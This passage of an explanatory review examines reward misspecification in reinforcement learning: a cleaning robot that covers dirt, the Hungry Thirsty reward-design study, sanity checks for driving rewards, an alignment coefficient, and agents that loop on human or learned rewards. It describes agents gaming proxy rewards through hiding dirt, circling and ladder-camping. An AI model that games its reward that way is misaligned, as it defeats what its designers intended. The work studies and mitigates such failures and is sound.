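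Their solution is to let the agent observe the weights and to keep updating them after deployment, so that the weights record how far each requirement has fallen behind. In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The guarantee still covers only long-run averages. That may be fine for monitoring, but a car could stay within a yearly limit on collisions even if they all happened in one month.

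### A robot that hides dirt under rugs

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, October 2026) applies the idea directly to reward hacking in a small experiment. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin one piece at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy is a cheap sensor's count of the cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts only dirt delivered to the bin.

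Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, ending with the maximum sensor count of 24 and delivering nothing. The other did the task as intended, averaging a count of 23.9 and delivering 3.6 pieces. The sensor counts are nearly the same, and covering is much easier to discover early in training.

Osei then trained one agent on changes in the sensor count and another on the same reward plus a penalty of 2 points for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end of the 40-step episode. Both also received a shaping reward for moving towards their next target.

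| | Sensor reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 500 | 800 |
| Demonstrations of honest cleaning | None | 20 episodes |
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces covered | 2 | 0 |
| Pieces delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |

The second agent clearly behaved better, but this is weak evidence for limits because Osei didn't impose one. The penalty stayed fixed at 2, so the agent maximised an ordinary weighted sum. The agents also trained on a single layout, and only the second had demonstrations and 300 extra episodes. The demonstrations seem to have mattered a great deal. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote them in the agent's memory, and its deliveries fell back towards those of the first agent even though the penalty was still there.

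A fixed penalty for covering dirt works here because the gain from covering is known. Covering a piece of dirt raises the sensor count by exactly 1, so any penalty above 1 outweighs the gain. The penalty for undelivered dirt is less reliable because it arrives only at the end and the agent's discount factor is 0.95. If the robot picks up dirt 14 steps before the end, it gains 1 point at once, while the later penalty of 2 is discounted to 2 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.98. Leaving aside the shaping reward, the robot then does better to pick up dirt and never deliver it than to leave it on the floor. The robot also can't observe how much time is left, so it can't tell when the penalty is due.

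The results suggest that this happened. Osei writes that the second agent's final policy was free of abandoned dirt, but also reports a total of one offence for it. Since the agent covered nothing, that offence must be a piece it was still carrying at the end. The first agent's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking cells, so a final count of 23 means that three pieces disappeared from the sensor's view, but the paper's totals give two.

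Osei also proves that in this grid, the rise in the sensor count equals the number of pieces delivered plus the number of offences. A hard cap of K offences would therefore keep deliveries within K of the rise in the sensor count. Osei hasn't tested such a cap, and a robot that never moves would also satisfy it.

The same equation weakens the claim that the method works without access to the true objective. A designer who can count the offences can subtract them from the rise in the sensor count to get the exact number of deliveries, and so could have rewarded deliveries directly. In most real tasks, nobody has a complete list of the ways to cheat, and a limit restricts only the behaviour that the designer has thought of and can measure.

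## Why designers misjudge the sum, and which checks catch it

Most of the remedies so far require the designer to know what the reward terms add up to. Working out the sum for a small task takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but even people trained in the field often skip it. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to write a reward for a simple gridworld. More than half submitted a reward whose optimal policy did the task badly.

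### Thirty designers and a hungry agent

Hungry Thirsty is a small gridworld with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some of the moves between squares. On each of 200 steps, the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry, so drinking helps only by allowing the agent to eat.

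A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. This section lists them in the order that Booth and colleagues use: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The task metric corresponds to (0, 0, 1, 1). All the available algorithms could learn from that reward, so nobody needed to add anything to it, but 97 percent of the participants did.

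The participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were doctoral students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates and one was a postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and settings such as the discount factor, train at least three agents, and submit the best combination. They thought aloud as they worked. Everyone received $40, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received another $10.

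Booth and colleagues then checked whether each reward encoded the task, separately from how well any agent had learned. For a given layout of food and water, they used value iteration, which calculates the value of every state directly, to find the best policy under the participant's reward and discount factor. They did the same for the task metric and ran both policies for 100 episodes. The reward was valid for that layout if the two policies kept the agent fed equally well, and it encoded the task if it was valid for all twelve possible layouts.

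Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 14 were valid with food and water in opposite corners. So 16 participants, or 53 percent, submitted a reward that did not encode the task. A better learning algorithm would not have helped them, because the test assumes an agent that finds the best policy.

### A reward for drinking forever

Participant P25 submitted the rewards (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1). P25 reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and deserved the maximum of 1, that quenched thirst was better than sated hunger, and that being both hungry and thirsty was worst. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

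A rough sum shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. The agent walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty, which takes ten steps on average, and walks back.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, neither hungry nor thirsty | 10 | 1 | 10 |
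| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 on average | 3.7 |

An agent that stays at the water is hungry but not thirsty, so it collects 0.3 on every step, more than twice the trip's average per step. P25 gave eating the highest reward, but eating requires the walk back, and the penalties on that walk cancel nearly all the reward earned at the food.

The sum leaves out discounting and the chance that the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food or while drinking. Including thirst on the way would make the trip look worse, because the agent has only a 39 percent chance of walking nine steps without getting thirsty and otherwise has to turn back without eating. If the agent can also get thirsty while drinking, staying at the water averages about 0.17 instead of 0.3, which is still better than the trip.

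With P25's other three numbers unchanged, this rough sum favors the trip over staying at the water only if the reward for being hungry but not thirsty is below about 0.05. That limit depends on the distance between food and water, which none of the four numbers includes. When food and water are only three steps apart, the same sum gives 0.49 per step for the trip, more than for staying at the water. This dependence on distance is probably why so many rewards passed in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones.

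Knowing that rewards accumulate didn't always prevent the mistake. P23 explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23 submitted (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1), which gives 0.5 for that state. With food and water nine steps apart, the rough sum, which ignores thirst, gives 0.50 per step for both the trip and staying put. Accounting for thirst makes staying the better option. Booth and colleagues confirmed by exact calculation that this reward fails with food and water in opposite corners. P23 would have had to add up the numbers to see that 0.5 was too much.

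### Ratings instead of amounts

Booth and colleagues summarised every statement in the transcripts and grouped the summaries into themes. They found that 83 percent of participants described ranking how good each state was, and about 30 percent mentioned that rewards accumulate or that some states occur more often than others. Some people, such as P23, must have done both. Booth and colleagues conclude that rewards failed to encode the task mainly because participants neglected accumulation. This conclusion comes from interpreting what people said, so it is less certain than the count of failed rewards, but P25's reward shows how a ranking can go wrong.

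The set-up may have encouraged people to rank states. They had to give one number per state, and most people would naturally fill in such a form with ratings. If they had been asked how many steps of hunger a step of eating was worth, they might have answered differently. But an earlier experiment found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who gave feedback to learning agents, so the form is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

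### Why trial and error hides the mistake

In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward. This may not expose a reward like P25's, even though an agent that stands at the water for 200 steps is hard to miss, because the behavior the designer sees depends on much more than the reward.

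In the study, whether a reward failed depended on the layout. Each time a participant trained a new agent, the program placed food and water in random corners and kept them there. The two are in adjacent corners in eight of the twelve possible layouts. Someone who trained only one agent on a reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of never seeing it with food and water in opposite corners, where most of the failures occurred.

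The algorithm and its settings also affect what the designer sees. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 rewards for Hungry Thirsty by giving each of the four numbers one of nine values from −1 to 1 and discarding the obviously wrong combinations. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, and ranked the rewards by how long the agents went without hunger over all of training. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 (same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (reverse order).

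| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that a reward that does better than another at γ = 0.99 has about a 54 percent chance of also doing better at γ = 0.8, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

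Changing γ changes the returns, so some change in the rankings is expected. But the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, doesn't change the return of any policy. The rankings still barely agreed after the learning rate changed, so much of the difference must come from how easily a given agent learns from a reward. A designer who keeps the reward that produced the agent that looked best is partly selecting for ease of learning, and may find out little about whether the totals are right.

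Noise probably exaggerates the effect, since each reward had only ten training runs and random variation pushes τ towards 0. To check that the differences were real, Booth and colleagues repeated some of the most extreme cases many more times. With the reward (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), agents went without hunger for about 87,000 to 102,000 of the 400,000 training steps at γ = 0.8, but for only 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99.

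Participants made this mistake too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried and abandoned a reward that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. P20 had tried (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1), which kept agents fed for about 138,000 steps over a full training run with an algorithm called DDQN, but then submitted (−5, 15, 5, 100), which kept them fed for about 1,000. This measure counts mistakes rather generously, because an abandoned reward had to do better under only one of the three algorithms, and the participant may have been using another. But it shows that further adjustment can make a reward worse.

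Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one tuned to help a particular algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the second freely and judge the results by the first.

The 53 percent figure is not an estimate of how often professional projects go wrong. The study covers one small gridworld, and its participants, nearly all of them students, had only an hour. Their bonus also depended on how well a trained agent performed, so a participant might reasonably have submitted an imperfect reward that happened to work with the chosen algorithm. An engineer with several weeks would have more chances to notice an agent that never eats. But a real project usually has far more than four numbers to set, and its designers may have no exact task metric to test them against.

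### Eight checks for a reward

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed a way to examine a reward without training an agent on it. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, in most cases with help from the people who wrote them. All eight groups that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

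Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a definite flaw, while failing one of the last four is a warning. The table's right-hand column links each check to the kinds of mistake described in the earlier sections.

| Check | What to look for | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for behaviour rather than outcomes, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Reward loops and bonuses that delay the finish |
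| Preference order | Two runs that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | Loops, early quitting and badly wrong weights |
| Indifference point | The level of risk at which a gamble earns as much as playing safe | Weights that allow too much risk |
| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in a trained agent that raises its return | Loops and exits that an agent has already found |
| Missing attribute | An outcome people care about that has no reward term | Omitted objectives |
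| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Double counting, which inflates a weight |
| Trial-and-error design | Changes made only because an agent then performed better | Rewards fitted to one algorithm |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, end conditions or step length | Totals that nobody outside the project can check |

The last check matters because a reward given on every step adds up to twice as much over the same period if the steps are half as long. Only one of the ten papers fully reported its reward, discount factor, end conditions and step length.

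Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications used unsafe shaping, meaning they rewarded or penalised ways of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or changing lanes, rather than results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers they studied closely used this kind of shaping, and none of the eight stated which part of the reward described the task and which part was there to speed up learning.

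### A crash against a parked car

To check the preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. The researchers could estimate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

One of the seven comes from a 2019 paper by Jianyu Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka. Every tenth of a second, the car earns points equal to its speed in metres per second, and a collision subtracts 10 points. At 5 metres per second, the car earns 10 points in a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 601.5 for the drive that ends in a crash and −50 for the parked car. A penalty of 10 may well have looked severe beside a reward of 5, but the car receives that reward more than a hundred times before it crashes.

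The other two rewards gave the parked car a higher return than the crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of crashing each one allowed. If a car completes its trip with probability p and crashes otherwise, driving and staying parked have the same expected return at some value of p. Above that value, driving has the higher expected return.

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross an intersection. The car lost 0.01 points on each 0.2-second step, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and that time runs out after 20 seconds, and they ignore discounting.

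- A successful crossing takes 20 steps and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- Waiting until time runs out takes 100 steps and returns −1.

Driving and waiting are equally good when

$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{9.1}{10.9} \approx 0.835$$

The car therefore does better to drive even if it crashes on nearly one attempt in six. At the break-even point, it makes about five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so the car would crash once every 0.11 kilometres.

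The step cost has a surprisingly large effect on this result. Without it, waiting would return 0, a successful crossing 1 and a crash −10, so the car would need ten safe crossings per crash to make driving worthwhile. A penalty of 0.01 per step, one-thousandth of the collision penalty, halves that number. A longer time limit reduces it further. The limit was 60 seconds for intersections where the car's view is blocked. If a crossing still takes four seconds, waiting now returns −3, and driving is worthwhile with fewer than two safe crossings per crash. The longer limit was presumably meant to leave time for caution, but it makes driving worthwhile at a higher crash rate.

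None of the nine rewards required a car to be anywhere near as safe as a human driver. Knox and colleagues made a rough estimate of how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. Even under the most cautious reward, a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drivers would score higher on average by driving than by staying parked.

These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, distances and typical drives, but the gap is so wide that better assumptions would hardly close it. The rewards also come from research in simulators, and one of the seven that favoured the crash was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The figures therefore show how researchers design rewards and don't measure how safely any car on the road drives.

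Large collision penalties can teach a clumsy agent to stand still, as in the earlier driving example, which is a reason to keep them small. For the crossing to be worthwhile only below one crash per 100,000 safe crossings, the penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. Knox and colleagues accept that a large penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive, but they object to making the reward permanently lenient to avoid this. They suggest starting with a better initial policy, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches the level that real driving requires.

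Comparing whole runs can also reveal a problem in a reward term that looks harmless. Knox and colleagues consider rewarding a car for the share of its route that it completes. This reward adds up to 1 over a full trip, and the car can't collect more by driving in loops. But a car that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never sets out on the others. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

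They also suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that designers can add the terms without arbitrary weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life when weighing small risks of death against costs. Other outcomes, such as a passenger's fright at late braking, would be harder to price.

Their criticism doesn't seem to have resolved the problem. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the context of Autonomous Driving* (2024), drawing on earlier work, still finds too little emphasis on how designers arrive at their rewards.

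### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A comparison of two runs can show that a reward is wrong, but not how wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn many such comparisons into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of a single run. A person who knows the task ranks a set of runs, the computer ranks the same runs by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

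$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that come in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that come in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, such as honest laps and dithering in the gridworld boat race. Y counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is the version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, so it runs from −1 to 1.

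In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A car that drives safely 90 percent of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. A person would probably rank the parked car higher. Comparing the four options two at a time gives six pairs, and the two rankings agree on the other five. The coefficient is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

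A designer shouldn't rely on the coefficient alone, because it counts every pair equally and training doesn't. Suppose a person ranks twelve runs and puts last the one where the agent is stuck in a reward loop. The reward ranks that run first but puts the other eleven in the same order as the person. Of the 66 pairs, 55 agree and 11 disagree, so the coefficient is again 0.67, yet an agent trained on this reward would learn the loop. The designer should therefore also check which pairs disagree, especially near the top of the reward's ranking.

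Potential-based shaping doesn't lower the coefficient, because it doesn't change how runs from the same starting state are ranked. Muslimani and colleagues prove this only for runs that never end, so the earlier warning about potential left over at the end of an episode still applies.

Eleven practitioners took part in a test of the coefficient, again on Hungry Thirsty. In each round, they saw two rewards and had to choose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of twelve runs. They did this with the rewards alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

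| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

More than half of the participants did no better than guessing when they had only the rewards, though the choices weren't subtle. In eleven of the twelve pairs that Muslimani and colleagues list, the worse reward was the one with a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, as in P25's reward. Two of the rewards, (−5, 0, 3.25, 5) and (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5), differ only in that number. Agents trained on the first were not hungry for an average of 31.6 steps out of 200, and agents trained on the second for 1.2.

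The experiment favoured the coefficient by using the task metric both to produce the "expert" ranking and to judge which reward was better. A real expert who misranked some runs would produce a less useful score. Participants' times also leave out the work of ranking the runs.

A later experiment was closer to ordinary reward design. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. All 11 saw the returns of each pair of runs and knew which run the expert preferred. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, and agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

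The difference was barely statistically significant, and with groups this small it could easily shrink in a larger study. The control group's average and standard error are consistent with one person succeeding almost every time and four failing almost every time. Seeing the total return of each run was apparently not enough for these five to do well, perhaps because changing one weight alters all the returns at once and people lose track. Participants who had the coefficient still revised their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore went on to have a computer learn the reward from the expert's comparisons.

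The coefficient can detect a loop, an early exit or a wrong weight if the ranked runs include one in which the mistake shows. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs that differ widely in behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from twelve such runs agreed fairly well with those from 1,200 runs (average correlation 0.83). In a larger task with more ways to misbehave, a coefficient from twelve runs would probably be less reliable.

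### Treating a written reward as evidence

With all these checks, the designer still has to correct the reward. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. According to Booth and colleagues, methods of this kind try to infer the true reward from the written one rather than maximising the written one literally.

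The results from Hungry Thirsty support this approach. Most participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts, but far fewer wrote rewards that worked in every layout. P23's four numbers are good evidence of what P23 wanted when food and water are close together, but poor evidence of what the agent should do when the two are far apart. A system that took this into account might be cautious about a layout with a long walk between them, where the same numbers lead to behaviour the designer may never have seen.

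A system that uses a reward as evidence of what the designer wanted needs a model of how designers make mistakes. If the model assumes that people calculate returns correctly, the system will infer that P25 wanted the agent to drink forever. Because people often set rewards by ranking states, a better model would treat the sizes of the four numbers as less reliable than their order. Even the order would be misleading here, because P25 ranked quenched thirst above sated hunger, and the task metric counts only hunger. Booth and colleagues suggest studying designers' systematic errors so that such methods can allow for them.

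Inverse reward design is best suited to correcting wrong weights. As Knox and colleagues point out, methods that learn a reward have traditionally assumed that people have chosen the right terms and that only the weights are unknown, so they can't add an objective that the designer left out. Without knowing the true reward, the designer also has no obvious way to tell whether an inferred one is right. Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same sanity checks to learned rewards as to handwritten ones.

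### Behaviour that nobody compared

Both Knox and colleagues' comparisons and the alignment coefficient cover only the runs someone has supplied. A careful designer checking the CoastRunners score might have compared a finished race with a crash at the first bend and a boat that never left the start. The score would probably have ranked all three correctly. The designer would have included circling in the lagoon only if someone had thought of it or an agent had already done it.

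A computer can widen the search by proposing cases. Booth and colleagues describe a method by He and Dragan (2021) that searches for environments in which a reward encourages the wrong behaviour and shows them to the designer. The designer can then revise the reward, but must first recognise the behaviour as wrong.

Value iteration goes further because it finds the best policy under a reward, even if nobody has imagined that policy. Booth and colleagues used it to determine that P25's agent would never leave the water. But it requires a world small enough to solve completely, and they also had an exact task metric to show that the policy was bad. In a larger task, the closest substitute is to train the strongest agent available and watch what it does, but this reveals only the loopholes that agent can find.

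## When human judgements of progress are added up as reward

People can train an agent without choosing reward values themselves. They watch it and press one key for approval and another for disapproval, or they pick the better of two short clips, and an algorithm works out a reward from these judgements. The agent still maximises the sum of the rewards. People usually approve of a step because it brings the agent closer to a goal, and they don't expect the agent to go back and repeat the step for more approval.

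### Praise as a message

Suppose an owner teaches a dog to walk up the garden path to the front door by praising each step towards it. The owner values the steps only because they lead to the door, so the praise reflects value (the return expected from that point on) rather than reward. A learner that takes the praise to mean "right way" will reach the door, but one that maximises total praise may earn more by walking back and forth on the path. If a step forward earns 1 point and a step back loses half a point, each step forward and back gains half a point.

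According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Ho, Littman and colleagues found in 2015 that people's feedback often reflects how good an action is compared with the best one available, not its immediate reward. They also showed that an agent that treats this feedback as immediate reward can have an incentive to remain in worthless states. The title of a 2019 paper by Ho and colleagues states its conclusion: *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. An algorithm that adds up reward counts a message ten times if a person repeats it ten times, even though the repetition doesn't change its meaning.

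### Trainers who rewarded going in circles

Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of *positive circuits*. It arises because people are generous with reward. In an earlier experiment they cite, 16 of 18 people gave positive feedback more often than negative feedback in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone checked their own records of 46 people who taught agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts of each. Eight of the Tetris trainers were this generous even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

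If most feedback is positive, some loop probably has a positive total. To test whether agents would exploit such loops, Knox and Stone used the records of 19 people who had trained the car, which has to rock back and forth between two hills to build up speed. Each trainer had pressed keys worth 1 and −1, and a program had learned to predict that trainer's feedback. Knox and Stone trained new agents with each set of predictions as a fixed reward, using different discount factors. Each agent trained for 4,000 episodes of at most 400 steps.

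With no discounting (γ = 1), all 19 rewards led to the worst possible performance by the end of training. At γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. Many of the undiscounted agents drove well at first, then quickly got worse. Yet for every trainer, the agent collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. All five of the undiscounted agents that Knox and Stone watched were going in loops.

These trainers had originally taught agents with γ = 0, which respond only to immediate feedback, and they might have behaved differently with a more far-sighted agent. So in a second experiment, 42 people recruited online each trained a simulated robot in real time, with the robot using one of five discount factors. The robot had to cross a 30-square maze, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Training stopped once the robot had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps.

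Success again fell as γ rose. The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006). The evidence for a difference between 0 and 0.9 was weaker (p = 0.03), and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been due to chance. With only seven to ten trainers in each group, the experiment can't establish the value of γ at which success starts to fall.

Some trainers seem to have adapted. At higher discount factors, trainers whose robots reached the goal had given less praise relative to punishment, and one trainer at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key worked. But the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers still produced at least one loop with a positive total. A third of the trainers gave more punishment than reward, and half of these still created such a loop.

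### Ignoring the future, or starting again

Knox and Stone's first remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Milder discounting may not be enough. Suppose a trainer gives 1 point for each correct move and nothing for a wrong one. If γ is above 0.618, an agent one step from its goal, like the imitating agent that stopped there, earns more by stepping back and forth than by finishing.

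Other researchers had already discounted human feedback heavily, apparently without remarking on it. Knox and Stone found that earlier projects used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, except for one that used 0.99. Each step in that project lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away still shrank to about 13 percent of its value.

An agent with γ = 0 can learn which moves its trainer approves of, but not the goal those moves serve. The trainer therefore has to teach every part of the route. If something blocks that route, the agent has no incentive to look for another. It also can't discover a better route than the one its trainer had in mind.

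*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested another remedy that avoids these drawbacks. When the robot reaches the goal, it goes straight back to the start and its rewards keep adding up. The task never ends, so the robot no longer gives up future praise by reaching the goal. Under the trainer's rule above, walking the route now earns 1 point per move, while stepping back and forth earns 1 point every two moves.

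In this version of the maze, agents generally did well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone describe the result at γ = 0.99 as the first success in far-sighted learning from human feedback. They also found evidence that far-sighted agents learned where the goal was as well as which moves led there, so these agents cope better when the maze changes.

The maze was small enough for the program to recalculate the value of every square about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, algorithms mostly update the values of states near the agent. When Knox and Stone restricted the updates in this way, performance fell, apparently because generous feedback was again causing problems. Restarting the task also can't help if a trainer's feedback adds up faster around some loop than along the route.

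### The agent at the top of the ladder

Pressing keys throughout training takes a lot of human time. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) uses comparisons instead. An annotator chooses the better of two clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give each moment a reward so that the sums over the clips predict the annotator's choices. The agents learned nine Atari games from up to 6,800 comparisons and some expert demonstrations, without access to the score. In most runs, a program replaced the annotator and chose the clip with the higher true reward, so that the researchers could compare the learned reward with the true one.

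Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from the best run in each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original agents. The reward they earned from the frozen model rose while their game scores collapsed.

Marklund and colleagues describe an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. The agent went to the top rung and stayed there. They explain that the learned reward gave credit to the top rung because it leads to the key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can collect reward indefinitely by standing on the ladder.

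This seems to describe the loop correctly, but the mistake may not have come from a person thinking ahead. The frozen reward models were apparently trained on the program's comparisons, and the program judged only the reward earned within each clip. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. Over 1,000 steps, the learned rewards generally matched the game's rewards well, but they matched less closely over 25 steps, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at the wrong moment. If a clip shows the agent climbing the last few rungs and taking the key, the network can assign reward to either the key or the rungs and still predict that the annotator will prefer the clip. Some of the goal's reward may therefore be assigned to the step before it, even if the annotator makes no mistake.

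The failure in Private Eye looks similar but may have another cause. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping and missing. They think the reward model had learned to reward *almost* catching the suspect, which they consider different from mistaking a means for an end. A near miss looks much like a catch, so the network may have failed to tell them apart.

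Human annotators did create loops of the expected kind. Ibarz and colleagues hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning and told them to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors still favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could therefore sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball, because this gave it an easy hit when play restarted. In games that require exploration, the contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This preference created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where agents got stuck repeating useless behaviour.

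Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. If people keep comparing clips during training, they soon see the agent exploiting a loophole and can rate that behaviour lower. This works well when the agent stands on a ladder, since anyone can see the problem, but it is less reliable when a 1.7-second clip of the bad behaviour looks like progress.

### A reward of 0.2 against a goal worth 20

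Marklund and colleagues simplify the ladder to three states. In the *common state*, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the *instrumental goal*, which is only a means to an end. There the agent loses 1 point per step and can either stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which earns M points and sends it back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

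Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. The agent then spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A full circuit takes 102 steps and earns 20 − 1 = 19 points, an average of about 0.19 per step, which is the highest the agent can achieve.

Suppose the learned reward for the instrumental goal is 0.2 instead of −1, and the other rewards are correct. A circuit earns 20.2 points in 102 steps, or 0.198 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.2 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever. Its true average reward is −1 per step, the worst any policy can achieve, because of a mistaken reward only one-hundredth the size of the reward for the terminal goal.

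The correct reward was −1, so a reward of 0.2 is an error of 1.2. People can easily make an error of this size when they judge a state by what it leads to. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of 18.6 and the terminal goal has a value of 19.8. The instrumental goal is worth nearly as much because an agent that reaches it is only one step from the 20 points.

Marklund and colleagues consider learned rewards that mix the true reward with this value:

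$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V$$

Here β measures how far the learned reward confuses the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The main theorem is that for any fixed β above 0, the agent ends up with an average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the example, a β of just over 0.06 is enough. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so it is about 0.002 for a goal worth M = 1,000 and an escape chance of ε = 0.001.

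They also show how a standard algorithm could lead to complete confusion. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state and choose by each step's reward plus the value of the state where it ends, but the algorithm assumes they choose by reward alone. With unlimited data, it learns a reward equal to the value function plus a constant. An agent maximising this reward stays at the instrumental goal as long as the terminal goal is worth more than about 1.01.

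Marklund and colleagues don't use discounting, but adding it to the example shows why Knox and Stone's remedy works. The table gives the mistaken reward needed to keep the agent at the instrumental goal when the other rewards are correct.

| Discount factor | Mistaken reward needed |
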